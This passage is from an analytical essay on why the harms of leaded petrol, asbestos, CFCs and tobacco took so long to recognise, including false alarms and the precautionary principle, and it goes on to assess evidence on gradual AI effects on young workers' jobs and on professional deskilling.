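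Substitutes for CFCs made the Montreal Protocol easier to tighten, but the treaty also brought those substitutes to market. DuPont, for example, had been waiting for governments to create demand for them. Spray cans were an exception, because their substitutes came before the rules. When a government waits for a substitute before regulating, the delay may be the reason nobody is developing one.

The ban also needed enforcement. After 2012 the decline in CFC-11, a banned gas, slowed unexpectedly. Monitoring stations traced much of the new emissions to eastern China, where some foam makers had resumed using it. Emissions fell again after the authorities cracked down.

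### Filters, low tar and tobacco tax

Smokers depend on cigarettes in a way that drivers never depended on lead. About two-thirds of American smokers say they want to stop, and fewer than one in ten succeed in a given year. For most of the twentieth century they had no other convenient source of nicotine.

Tobacco companies offered worried smokers filter cigarettes, which seemed safer. These rose from about 1 per cent of American cigarette sales in 1950 to about half by 1960. From 1952 to 1956, the filter in one brand, Kent, contained blue asbestos.

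Later, cigarette companies advertised "low tar" cigarettes. The tar figure came from a machine that took a puff of fixed size once a minute. Manufacturers put tiny holes in the filter, so the machine drew in air along with the smoke and recorded less tar. Smokers often blocked the holes with their lips or fingers, or puffed harder and more often, to get the nicotine they were used to. If the holes halve the tar and nicotine in each puff, a smoker who inhales twice as much gets the same amount of both as before, although the advertised tar figure has fallen by half.

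In 2001 the US National Cancer Institute found no convincing evidence that these design changes had reduced disease. The judge who ruled against the companies in 2006 also barred them from using terms such as "low tar" and "light". Nobody knows how many smokers would have quit if they had not switched to one of these brands.

Governments depend on tobacco too. China's government owns the largest cigarette maker in the world, and tobacco brings it more than a trillion yuan a year in taxes and profits. Raising tobacco taxes can increase revenue and reduce smoking at the same time, at least for a while. In richer countries, a 10 per cent rise in price cuts sales by about 4 per cent. If a packet costs 10 dollars, including 5 dollars of tax, another dollar of tax raises the price by 10 per cent. For every 100 packets sold before, shops now sell 96, and tax revenue rises from 500 to 576 dollars.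 The need for revenue therefore gives finance ministries a reason to keep cigarettes on sale, but not a reason to keep taxes on them low.

No country with many smokers has kept a general ban on cigarettes. Governments have instead combined taxes with advertising bans, warnings and smoke-free buildings. A World Health Organization treaty adopted in 2003 commits its members to such measures. About 42 per cent of American adults smoked in 1965, and about 10 per cent do today.

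### Asbestos bans and buildings

The European Union imported more than 800,000 tonnes of asbestos a year until 1980, and 100,000 tonnes in 1993, according to Gee and Greenberg. France then banned it, and Canada, a large exporter, complained to the World Trade Organization and lost. In 1999 the EU told its members to end the remaining uses of white asbestos by 2005. By then at least seven-eighths of the market had already gone. The ban exempted some chlorine plants, which used asbestos sheets to keep the chlorine apart from the other products.

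In 1989 the EPA ordered companies to phase out nearly all asbestos products, but a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, struck down most of the rule in 1991. The judges said the agency had not shown that it had chosen the least burdensome way to control the risk, as the law then required. It had counted the lives saved only up to 2000, although the cancers take decades to appear. It also had not properly weighed the dangers of substitutes, such as the chance that cars with different brake linings would crash more often.

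American use of asbestos fell from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to a few hundred a year by the early 2020s. Lawsuits were a major cause. The Fifth Circuit opened the way for them in 1973 by upholding an insulation worker's claim against manufacturers (Gelman, 2026, *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*). Johns-Manville, the world's biggest asbestos company, was still profitable when it filed for bankruptcy in 1982 to deal with such claims. The claims made asbestos too expensive to sell, but only after thousands of people had fallen ill.

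Congress dropped the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016. In March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of white asbestos, including chlorine diaphragms, sheet gaskets and some brake parts. It gave some chlorine producers up to 12 years to convert. In 2025 the agency said it would reconsider the rule, but it abandoned that plan in July.

Chemical industry associations challenged the ban in court because they thought it went too far, while the steelworkers' union, two firefighters' unions and public health groups thought it did not go far enough. On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges without considering whether the rule was sound. The judges held in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (Engelhardt, 2026) that no challenger had standing, meaning that none had shown an injury that entitled it to sue. The industry groups had not proved which companies were their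 members when they sued. The steelworkers' union had described thousands of exposed workers without naming one. One of the firefighters' unions cited data showing that firefighters develop mesothelioma at twice the usual rate, but the judges called the claim of increased risk conjecture.

Long latency makes that test hard to pass. People who breathe asbestos this year may not learn for forty years whether it harmed them, so they can hardly show that the injury is imminent.

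The ban stands, but the court has not endorsed it. Two months earlier, another panel had struck down a similar rule on methylene chloride, a solvent. The National Law Review article *TSCA Upheaval* suggests that decision could disrupt the agency's chemical rules as much as the 1991 ruling did.

None of these rules removes the asbestos already in buildings, and Gelman notes that the American ban still doesn't regulate it. Britain imported at least 1.5 million tonnes between 1964 and 1973, and much of it went into walls, ceilings and pipe insulation. A London surgeon who died of mesothelioma at 47 had breathed asbestos dust as a student between 1966 and 1973, in tunnels with damaged pipe insulation under the Middlesex Hospital. Removing asbestos badly can release more fibres than leaving it in place, so owners often seal and monitor it. Electricians who later drill through the wall are then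 at risk.

### Replacements that did harm

Refiners who removed lead from petrol had to prevent engine knock some other way. Many used more aromatic hydrocarbons, a group that includes benzene, which causes leukaemia. From 1979 American refiners also added methyl tertiary-butyl ether (MTBE), and in the 1990s they used much more of it because federal law required cleaner-burning petrol in smoggy cities. MTBE dissolves easily in water, and it leaked from underground tanks. Even a tiny amount makes water taste of turpentine. In 1996 Santa Monica, California, had to close wells that supplied about half its drinking water.

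MTBE did far less harm than lead, and scientists have not established that it causes cancer in people. But companies again put a chemical into the fuel of nearly every car in a region before anyone had checked where it would end up. American refiners stopped using MTBE in 2006, mostly in favour of ethanol, which General Motors had studied 90 years earlier.

The main replacements for CFCs were hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and hardly affect ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Andersen and colleagues cite a forecast that uncontrolled HFCs would warm the planet by up to 0.5°C by 2100. In 2016 governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, amended the Montreal Protocol to phase them down. Replacing CFCs still helped the climate, because CFCs are also greenhouse gases and most are stronger than HFCs. The treaty should prevent 0.5 to 1.0°C of warming by the middle of this century,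 compared with a future in which production of ozone-depleting gases had kept growing by 3 per cent or more a year.

Many smokers have switched to electronic cigarettes, which deliver nicotine without burning tobacco. Most experts think e-cigarettes are much less harmful than smoking. But they have been on sale for only about twenty years, so nobody can yet know the effects of forty years of use.

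### How long relief took, and who is still exposed

How long the harm takes to decline depends on how long the substance persists and how long the disease takes to develop. The table starts from when exposure or emissions began to fall, so that the cases can be compared fairly.

| Product | Exposure or emissions began to fall | First clear relief | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol, United States | About 1976 | Average blood lead down by more than a third by 1980 | About 4 years |
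| CFCs, worldwide | About 1988 | Chlorine in the stratosphere peaked around 2000 | About 12 years |
| Cigarettes, American men | 1963 | Lung cancer death rate fell from about 1990 | About 27 years |
| Asbestos, Britain | 1973 | Mesothelioma deaths began to fall around 2020 | More than 45 years |

Blood lead fell quickly because blood mostly reflects recent exposure, but exposed children had already lost IQ points that they would not get back. A smoker who quits benefits sooner than the national figures suggest. The extra risk of heart disease falls by about half within a year or so, and after ten years the risk of lung cancer is about half that of someone who kept smoking.

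All four products still expose people in 2026. Small piston-engined aircraft burn leaded fuel, a use American regulators hope to end by 2030. Lead from old exhaust will stay in city soil for centuries. CFCs still leak from old refrigerators and insulating foam. Mines, mainly in Russia, Kazakhstan and China, produce more than a million tonnes of asbestos a year, down from two million in 1998. Builders in Asia use much of it for roofing sheets. More than a billion people still use tobacco.

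## Which conditions explain quick and slow recognition

Most experts took about fifty years from the first warning to accept that leaded petrol harmed children, but only 11 to 14 years to accept that CFCs damaged the ozone layer. Six conditions might explain such differences. The table gives a judgement, with a reason, for each product on each condition, and its last two rows give the delays.

| | Leaded petrol | Asbestos | CFCs | Cigarettes |
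|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latency | Short. Lead lowers a young child's IQ within a few years. | Long. Scarring takes ten years or more, mesothelioma about 40. | Medium. The gases take years to rise to the stratosphere. | Long. Lung cancer usually follows decades of smoking. |
| Measuring the harm | Very hard. Everyone carried lead, and nobody tested children who seemed well. | Moderate. Death records showed it to anyone who traced former workers. | Easy over Antarctica, where Halley had readings from before the damage. Hard elsewhere. | Easy. Death certificates recorded the cancer, and non-smokers gave a baseline. |
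| Attribution | Very hard. Poverty and poor housing also lower test scores. | Easy for mesothelioma, which has almost no other cause. Hard for lung cancer. | Moderate. Rival theories predicted different gases in the air, so one expedition could test them. | Moderate. Lung cancer has other causes, but smokers had over ten times the risk. |
| Mechanism at the time of warning | Partly known. Doctors knew lead was a poison, but not what small doses did. | Mostly unknown. Inspectors saw only that the dust was sharp. | Known. Chemists deduced the harm from it, but missed the reactions on clouds. | Unknown. Nobody traced the damage to a particular gene until 1996. |
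| Industry resistance | Strong. Industry paid for nearly all the research for forty years. | Strong. Companies held back results. | Moderate. Makers disputed the theory, but outside chemists could check it. | Very strong. Companies campaigned for about fifty years. |
| Substitutes | Good. Other countries already used alcohol blends. | Mixed. Brakes and chlorine plants were hard to convert. | Good for spray cans, poor for refrigerators. | Poor. Smokers had no other convenient source of nicotine. |
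| Warning to recognition | About 50 years | 32 years for scarring, about 20 for lung cancer, 4 for mesothelioma | 11 to 14 years | 14 years from the first large studies, about 50 from the first suspicion |
| Recognition to control | None | More than 30 years after the cancers | None | Decades |

### Which conditions go with the delays

The difficulty of measuring a harm and attributing it to its cause most closely matches how long the harm took to be recognized. The harm from leaded petrol was the hardest of the four to measure and attribute, and it took the longest to be recognized. The harm from cigarettes was easier to measure and attribute, and experts accepted it fairly quickly once large studies began, despite the industry's campaign.

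Latency is a poor guide to how long a harm takes to be recognized. Lead harmed children within a few years, but this took half a century to recognize. Latency has more effect on when the first warning comes, because doctors cannot report a disease that has not appeared, and on how soon the harm declines after people stop using the product.

Knowing the mechanism helped chemists warn about CFCs before anyone had measured any damage. But most people were convinced by a large hole in the ozone over Antarctica, which the chemists had not predicted from that mechanism. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, but that knowledge did little to protect children in the 1950s.

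The availability of substitutes is associated with how long control took. Shoppers soon gave up CFC spray cans, which were easy to replace. Leaded petrol had a substitute from the start, but this made little difference while officials believed the fuel was harmless.

With six conditions and only four products, someone could make almost any condition appear to explain why some harms were recognized sooner than others. Comparisons within a single product are better evidence, because the makers, users and law stay much the same.

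### Two cancers from the same dust

Doctors described lung cancer in asbestos workers during the 1930s, but British experts were not convinced that asbestos caused it until Richard Doll's study of 1955. J. C. Wagner published his mesothelioma cases in 1960, and experts accepted the link to asbestos by 1964. The same fibres caused both cancers, and the same companies had the same reasons to resist. Mesothelioma also takes longer to develop, which should have made its link to asbestos slower to recognize.

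Lung cancer and mesothelioma differ mainly in how many cases would occur without asbestos. Suppose a mining district would normally have 100 lung cancers in ten years. Chance alone often moves that count up or down by 10 or 20, so 20 extra cases from asbestos could go unnoticed. If the same district would normally have one mesothelioma in a century, the probability of five in ten years by chance is about one in 13 million, and a local doctor could notice those five cases without any statistics.

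The contrast is imperfect. By 1960 doctors knew that asbestos caused two other diseases, and research on smoking had taught them how to study cancer. Canadian companies may also have known of mesothelioma in their miners since the late 1940s, which would make the delay about fifteen years. That possibility also makes it doubtful that the European Environment Agency should have classed mesothelioma before 1959 as "ignorance", its term for cases in which the harm is still unknown. Germany recognized lung cancer with asbestosis as an occupational disease in 1943, twelve years before Doll's study, so recognition is not always slow when the disease is common.

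Smoking shows a similar contrast. In 1964 the US Surgeon General's committee accepted that cigarettes caused lung cancer in men, which killed male smokers at almost 11 times the rate of nonsmokers. The committee did not accept that smoking caused heart disease, which killed male smokers at about 1.7 times the rate of nonsmokers, although heart disease accounted for more of the smokers' extra deaths. American reports called smoking a cause of heart disease only in the 1970s. New York and other places banned leaded fuel soon after five refinery workers exposed to tetraethyl lead became delirious and died in 1924, but the loss of a few IQ points in millions of children went unnoticed for decades.

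### Thalidomide, vinyl chloride and DES

Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in October 1957 as a sedative, and many women took it for morning sickness. If they took it between about the third and fifth weeks after conception, their babies were often born with very short arms or legs, or none. In November 1961 the Hamburg paediatrician Widukind Lenz told the manufacturer, Grünenthal, that he suspected the drug was the cause. The company resisted, but withdrew the drug in Germany within two weeks, after a newspaper reported his suspicion.

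Most doctors had never seen a baby with the limb defects that thalidomide caused, so a few cases in one city were alarming. The mothers had taken the drug only months earlier, and many could remember it or find the prescription. Even so, nobody connected the defects to the drug for four years, and some doctors suspected fallout from nuclear tests. Because of the delay, about 10,000 babies were affected worldwide.

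The drug also damaged nerves in adults. From 1959, Grünenthal received reports of numb or tingling hands and feet, and a Scottish doctor described several cases in the *British Medical Journal* in December 1960. Tingling feet have many causes, especially in older people, and these reports led only to gradual restrictions.

Vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic, took much longer to cause harm. In January 1974 the tyre and plastics company B. F. Goodrich announced that three workers at its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of angiosarcoma of the liver, a cancer that doctors diagnosed only about 25 times a year in the United States. Most of the workers who developed it had been exposed for well over ten years. By October the government had cut the legal limit in factory air from 500 parts per million to one.

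The European Environment Agency calls its chapter on vinyl chloride "a saga of secrecy". An Italian scientist had already found that the chemical caused cancer in rats, and American manufacturers who knew this had agreed to keep it confidential. The secrecy probably delayed the warning by a year or more. But once three men from one factory had died of the same cancer, the danger was soon recognized, because most doctors never see a case of that disease.

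The third case is diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that doctors gave pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. American regulators advised against it in 1971, after researchers found that the mothers of seven young women with a rare vaginal cancer had taken the drug during pregnancy. The cancer had appeared 14 years or more after the mothers took it. According to the European Environment Agency, animal experiments had shown in the 1930s that DES could cause cancer, and a 1954 study found that it did not prevent miscarriages. Recognition was quick once the human cases appeared, but it came more than 30 years after the animal experiments.

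All three harms were rare and distinctive. Thalidomide's also appeared quickly, which helped, but the other two show that a harm can take decades to develop and still be easy to recognize once it appears.

### Cases chosen after the event

These products were chosen for this comparison because they turned out to be harmful. Suppose officials receive 100 warnings and 20 are correct. A historian who studies only those 20 will conclude that every warning was right and every delay a mistake. The historian would conclude the same if only one of the 100 were correct.

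The histories also leave out any harm that nobody has recognized yet. Judging by the contrasts above, these are probably harms that slightly worsen a common problem. The known cases therefore make recognition look quicker and more reliable than it is.

Hindsight can also make early doubts look less supported by the evidence than they were. In 1975 Richard Scorer, a British atmospheric scientist, said of CFCs that the "only thing that has accumulated so far is a number of theories". The European Environment Agency quotes this as an unsupported assurance of safety. But nobody had measured any ozone loss by then, and predictions of its size changed several times over the next ten years. Scorer was wrong to treat the lack of measurements as reassuring, but he described the evidence fairly well.

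The agency searched for false alarms in 2001 and found none good enough to print, but the search was a weak test because it relied largely on industry representatives to supply them. People the editors consulted recommended *Facts versus Fears*, an American publication with some 25 examples. The editors offered to print the strongest half dozen, but when the people who had recommended the book looked more closely, they did not think the cases were strong enough.

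Two other cases suggested to the editors are hard to judge, the ban on dumping sewage sludge in the North Sea and the "millennium bug". Companies spent heavily before 2000 to correct computers that might misread the date, and little went wrong, but that alone doesn't show whether the danger was small or the repairs worked.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, made a much more thorough search for the agency's 2013 volume. They collected 88 cases that critics had described as needless alarms and checked each against scientific reviews. To count as a false alarm, a case had to meet two conditions. A government had to have acted on the suspected risk, and later evidence had to show with "high confidence", meaning at least 67 per cent, that the risk did not exist. The entries in their published list add up as follows:

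| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 |
| Nobody regulated the suspected risk | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Acting on one risk would have increased another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms led to a mass vaccination against swine flu, a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and the planting of extra maize in case a disease returned. Only the saccharin and irradiated food alarms resemble the cases in this comparison, in which somebody wanted to sell a product and officials had to decide whether it was safe.

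The critics' lists of false alarms were often careless, since they included real problems such as acid rain and the destruction of the ozone layer. But the reviewers' conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between" depends heavily on their definition, which requires evidence that the suspected hazard is harmless. Such evidence is very hard to get. When they wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had assessed hundreds of substances and classified only one as probably not causing cancer. Most false alarms will therefore be counted as unsettled.

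Of the 32 cases that the review judged plainly real or plainly false, four were false, or one in eight. If every unsettled and every unregulated alarm also proved false, the share would be 47 out of 75, or nearly two thirds. The true share is somewhere between, because some of those alarms were certainly justified. The Dalkon Shield, for instance, a contraceptive device on the unregulated list, injured thousands of women. Even a settled figure would cover only alarms that critics had chosen to attack, not warnings in general.

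Some verdicts are also debatable. The list counts the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, but American food regulators generally regard it as safe. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently. Many of the judgements are old, since *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) had reported the 88 cases six years earlier.

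A more basic difficulty is that most of the governments in the study did not act on weak evidence. Hansen and Tickner themselves suggest that the number is low partly because agencies worry about regulating needlessly, and courts and procedures hold them back. If so, the number shows how rarely cautious regulators regulate needlessly, but not how often they would if they acted on much weaker evidence, as the precautionary principle recommends.

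### The warning about mobile phones

The European Environment Agency issued an early warning about mobile phones and brain tumours in September 2007. In 2009 it said the evidence was "still very limited, and much contested" but had become stronger. It asked governments and companies to reduce exposure, especially for children, by encouraging texting and hands-free sets. It also asked for warning labels, a review of the radiation limits and money for independent research.

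Hardell, Carlberg and Gee review the evidence in *Mobile phone use and brain tumour risk*. Lennart Hardell's own studies in Sweden found that people who had used a mobile phone for more than ten years had 2.5 times the usual odds of glioma, a type of brain tumour. For those who began before the age of 20, the figure was 3.1. Interphone, a study in 13 countries, found an increase only among the heaviest users, who had spent at least 1,640 hours on the phone and had 1.4 times the usual odds. In May 2011 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified the radiation from mobile phones as "possibly carcinogenic".

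The European Environment Agency's warning about mobile phones and brain tumours had much in common with earlier warnings that proved right. Independent scientists had repeated the finding, the risk seemed to rise with use, and industry had paid for more than a quarter of the Interphone study. Hardell and colleagues compared the attacks on researchers with what had happened over asbestos, lead and tobacco. One of those colleagues, David Gee, worked for the agency and so was also defending its warning.

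Both sets of studies asked people who already had a tumour how much they had used a phone years before. Errors in their answers can easily produce an odds ratio of 1.4. Suppose phones are harmless and 10 per cent of people are heavy users, whether or not they have a tumour. If another 3.5 in every 100 patients are wrongly counted as heavy users because they overestimate their calls, the odds ratio comes out at 1.4. Errors would have to be far larger to produce smoking's odds ratio of 14. Hardell and colleagues reply that faulty memory should have affected all tumours alike, yet they found no consistent increase in meningioma, another type. That is a fair point, but patients with different tumours may not make the same mistakes.

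Later studies recorded phone use before anyone fell ill. One followed about 776,000 British women for an average of 14 years and found no more brain tumours among phone users than among other women. In 2024 a review commissioned by the World Health Organization examined 63 studies published between 1994 and 2022 and concluded, with moderate certainty, that phone use probably does not increase the risk of brain tumours. The pooled risk of glioma among users was 1.01 times that of non-users, with a plausible range of 0.89 to 1.13, and the risk did not rise with years of use or hours of calls.

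National statistics support the same conclusion. If ten years of use multiplied the risk by 2.5, and 80 per cent of adults had used phones for that long, a country's glioma rate would have risen to 2.2 times its old level. No country with good records has seen a rise close to that. Hardell and colleagues argue that the Swedish register misses cases, and they cite rising counts of brain tumours in Denmark. Microwave News' *The Precarious Case* also challenges a claim that cancer registers are "virtually complete". But a register would have missed an increase of that size only if it had started missing more than half of all cases just as phones spread.

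Some doubt remains, because another review for the World Health Organization found in 2025 that radio waves had caused more brain and heart tumours in male rats, though mostly at doses well above those people get from phones. Cancers that take forty years to develop could also still appear. Still, the 2007 warning was probably wrong, or the risk is too small for very large studies to detect. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* criticizes scientists who wait for very strong evidence before accepting that something is harmful, but those who waited on mobile phones seem to have been right.

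### What a false alarm costs

The phone warning caused little disruption, because people could keep their phones and text or use a headset. Some people worried needlessly, and Belgium banned the sale of phones designed for children under seven. The swine flu programme was much more expensive.

In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one died. Scientists expected the strain to return the next winter, and President Ford asked Congress for 135 million dollars to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people had the vaccine before the programme stopped in December. The strain never came back, but the vaccine seemed to cause Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that can paralyse or kill, in roughly one person in 100,000 to 200,000, which implies 200 to 400 cases.

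Hansen and Tickner put the programme's direct cost at about 124 million dollars, and the lawsuits probably cost another 100 million. A flu pandemic in 1968 had cost the country 3.9 billion dollars. On money alone, the programme was worth trying if the chance of a similar pandemic was above about 6 per cent, or 12 per cent if the vaccine would have prevented only half the damage. That was a reasonable bet. But one government adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the flu reappeared. The director of the programme's lead agency thought distributing it would then take too long. Storing the vaccine would still have cost money, but it would have avoided injuring people with a vaccine they turned out not to need.

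The harm from restricting irradiated food was less visible. Irradiation kills bacteria, and one official American estimate was that treating a tenth of the country's poultry would save up to 50 million dollars a year. Someone who gets food poisoning from untreated chicken is unlikely to blame the restrictions, just as a smoker with lung cancer may never suspect asbestos. But better hygiene might have prevented many of the same illnesses, so nobody knows how much harm the restrictions did.

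An alarm can also do harm when governments reject it. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and colleagues suggested, from a study of 12 children, that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine might be linked to autism. Large studies found no link. Health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, so the review did not count the case as a false alarm. But many parents refused the vaccine, and in 2012–13 a measles outbreak around Swansea, Wales, infected more than a thousand people, many of them unvaccinated.

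Austin Bradford Hill thought the strength of evidence required should depend on what people would have to give up. In his 1965 lecture on causation he wrote that "relatively slight evidence" might justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, clearly alluding to thalidomide. He wanted "fair evidence" before replacing a workplace oil that probably caused cancer, and very strong evidence before making people stop smoking or burning coal at home. By that standard, the agency's advice to use a headset needed little evidence, but a ban on mobile phones would have needed far more than anyone had in 2007.

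## Gradual effects of AI that can and cannot be measured and attributed

Bradford Hill advised requiring stronger evidence for measures that ask people to give up more, but following that advice requires knowing how strong the evidence is. For the slow harms that people suspect AI of causing, its strength varies widely. Payroll records show that young workers are losing ground in jobs that AI could do, but they don't show why. Nobody keeps a comparable record of how far governments and companies still respond to ordinary people.

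The history of the four older products suggests five things to check about each suspected harm: whether anyone records who is exposed, whether an unexposed group remains for comparison, how long the harm takes to appear, what else could cause it, and whether anyone knows the mechanism. A harm that is hard to measure or attribute may still be serious. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that officials who wait for evidence will neglect whatever is hard to study. They give the example of bias in language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Training a model not to insult a group of people openly is fairly easy, but trained models still associate different groups with different words and ideas.

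### Jobs for young workers

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the American payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. For every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, there were about 89 by June 2026 in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, 19 per cent fewer than the roughly 110 in the rest. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4 per cent, compared with 6 per cent overall, so the study found no sign of widespread job losses.

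The payroll records do not show who uses AI, so the researchers inferred each person's exposure from their occupation. They used ratings of how much of an occupation's work a language model could do, and figures from the AI developer Anthropic on which tasks people bring to its chatbot, Claude. This is a little like estimating a child's lead exposure from the child's street, and it can miss differences between people in the same occupation.

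Several details suggest that AI is involved. Firms hired fewer young people in exposed occupations but did not dismiss more of them. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly ask Claude to do a task for them, and employment was flat or rising where they mostly ask it to help. AI could plausibly have this effect because new graduates depend heavily on written knowledge, which language models learn well, while experienced workers also know things that nobody has written down. The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025 and has kept growing.

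Other details weaken the case that AI was the cause. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. The gap shrank to 9 points when the researchers adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation. It was 8 points when they also adjusted for interest rates and remote work, and a gap of that size could be due to chance. Adjusting for education may remove part of AI's own effect, since AI is best at what formal education teaches, so the true effect probably lies between the adjusted and unadjusted figures. The exposed occupations had also pulled 13 points ahead during the pandemic, and that lead was already shrinking before ChatGPT appeared. It was gone by late 2022, and they then fell about 17 points behind.

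The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, it was about 2 points in a large government survey, with a plausible range that includes zero, compared with 13 points in the payroll sample. The payroll sample contains too many large firms and too few shops and restaurants. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

### The rival explanation from remote work

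Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, think researchers may be blaming AI for an effect of working from home. Beginners are harder to supervise and teach when they are not in the office, so firms may prefer people who already know the job. The occupations best suited to remote work are largely the ones most exposed to AI, and the two rankings have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean the same order.

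Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. AI exposure and remote work, taken separately, each predicted a fall of around five percentage points in the share of new hires going to junior workers by 2025. When they put both into the same calculation, the effect of remote work remained and that of AI mostly disappeared. Firms and regions that had actually offered remote work in 2021 and 2022 also hired fewer juniors later.

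The jobs gap is far smaller than smoking's effect on lung cancer, so a modest confounder could produce all of it. Suppose, with invented figures, that remote work cuts junior employment by 25 per cent in jobs that can be done remotely, and that these make up 85 per cent of the jobs exposed to AI and 15 per cent of the others. Employment would fall by about 21 per cent in the exposed jobs and 4 per cent in the others. That is a fall of 18 per cent in the exposed jobs relative to the others, even if AI had no effect.

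More data of the same kind will not easily settle the question. At a correlation of 0.77, estimating the effect of AI while allowing for remote work takes roughly two and a half times as much data as estimating it alone. The American study covered hundreds of millions of hires, but these exposure ratings differ only between occupations, and it had just over 600 occupations to compare.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis on the payroll records as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted fewer young hires. They also found the gap in jobs that people cannot do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. The disagreement may come from the data, since Lambert and Schindler used online CVs and job advertisements. They do not rule out large effects of AI on work, and their evidence ends in 2025.

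Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the share of junior hires began to fall in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT was released. This timing favours remote work over AI as the first cause. The article also suggests that remote work put routine office tasks into a form that machines could read. If so, remote work and AI may have worked together, as asbestos and smoking did, and it would make little sense to divide the lost jobs between them.

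Interest rates also rose in 2022, but they explain less of the gap. Iscenko and Millet (2026) called the original diagnosis flawed, which led Brynjolfsson and colleagues to test whether the exposed occupations were more sensitive to borrowing costs. Accounting for that sensitivity barely changed the gap, which has kept growing since rates came down.

Surveys of graduates have so far found little sign that AI has affected their employment. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at American unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when many new graduates are looking for work. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers or rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting those who wanted a job but had stopped looking raised the rate by nearly two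 percentage points but did not change the conclusion. The study also found some link between unemployment and remote work.

This conflicts with the payroll study less than it seems to. A graduate who hoped to become a programmer and now works in a warehouse counts as employed. The survey is also too small to show much about young people in a particular occupation.

A more direct test would compare firms that use AI with firms that don't. A study of more than 21,000 American firms, described in NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), found that the firms that spent most on AI increased their entry-level staff by 12 per cent in the two years after adopting it. But growing firms can more easily afford both new software and new staff, so the increase may reflect the firms' success rather than an effect of AI.

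If AI is reducing junior hiring, beginners are harmed within months, but the resulting drop in experienced workers would take fifteen or twenty years to appear. By then, many other changes could make it hard to attribute to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now plan to update their main figures every month, but they acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that estimates accounting for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method.

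### Doctors who used AI and then worked without it

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some hospitals use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. A 2024 review of 44 randomised trials found that doctors detected at least one adenoma in about 45 per cent of patients with this help and 37 per cent without it.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied whether doctors who had become used to AI assistance in colonoscopy did worse without it. Four Polish centres introduced AI at the end of 2021 as part of a trial, and from then on the date of the appointment determined whether the doctor used it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Their paper, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in August 2025, reported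 that doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

An earlier American study linked each extra percentage point in a doctor's detection rate to a 3 per cent lower risk of bowel cancer in that doctor's patients. If the link is causal, a six-point fall would raise that risk by about a fifth. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

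Critics noticed that the centres did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, and hurried doctors may miss more. The patients may also have differed. The detection rate with AI in the second period was 25.3 per cent, lower than the doctors' rate without it a few months earlier. Either the doctors had lost so much skill that AI could not make up for it, or something else had lowered every result. The study had no centres that went without AI during the same months, which leaves both explanations possible. Three months also seems a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill, though perhaps they were only paying less attention.

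Later experiments have mostly tested whether people learn less with AI, which is easier to study because researchers can decide who gets it. In January 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published a trial, done with Anthropic, in which 52 programmers learned to use an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without. The assistant did not make the programmers significantly faster. People who asked it to explain things scored higher than those who let it write the code.

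A 2025 study of nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school pupils produced a similar result. Pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did much better during practice but 17 per cent worse than other pupils in an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the loss.

These trials make it plausible that people learn less when a machine does the work. But they lasted only hours or weeks, so they do not show whether a surgeon or pilot with twenty years' experience would lose a skill, or how quickly it would return. Hospitals already record adenoma detection, so they could repeat the Polish study with a proper comparison group, but few other professions measure performance as regularly.

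### Programmers unwilling to work without AI

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has described what happens when exposed people refuse to join the unexposed group (METR, 2026). In early 2025 it ran an experiment with experienced open-source programmers. They listed their tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed.

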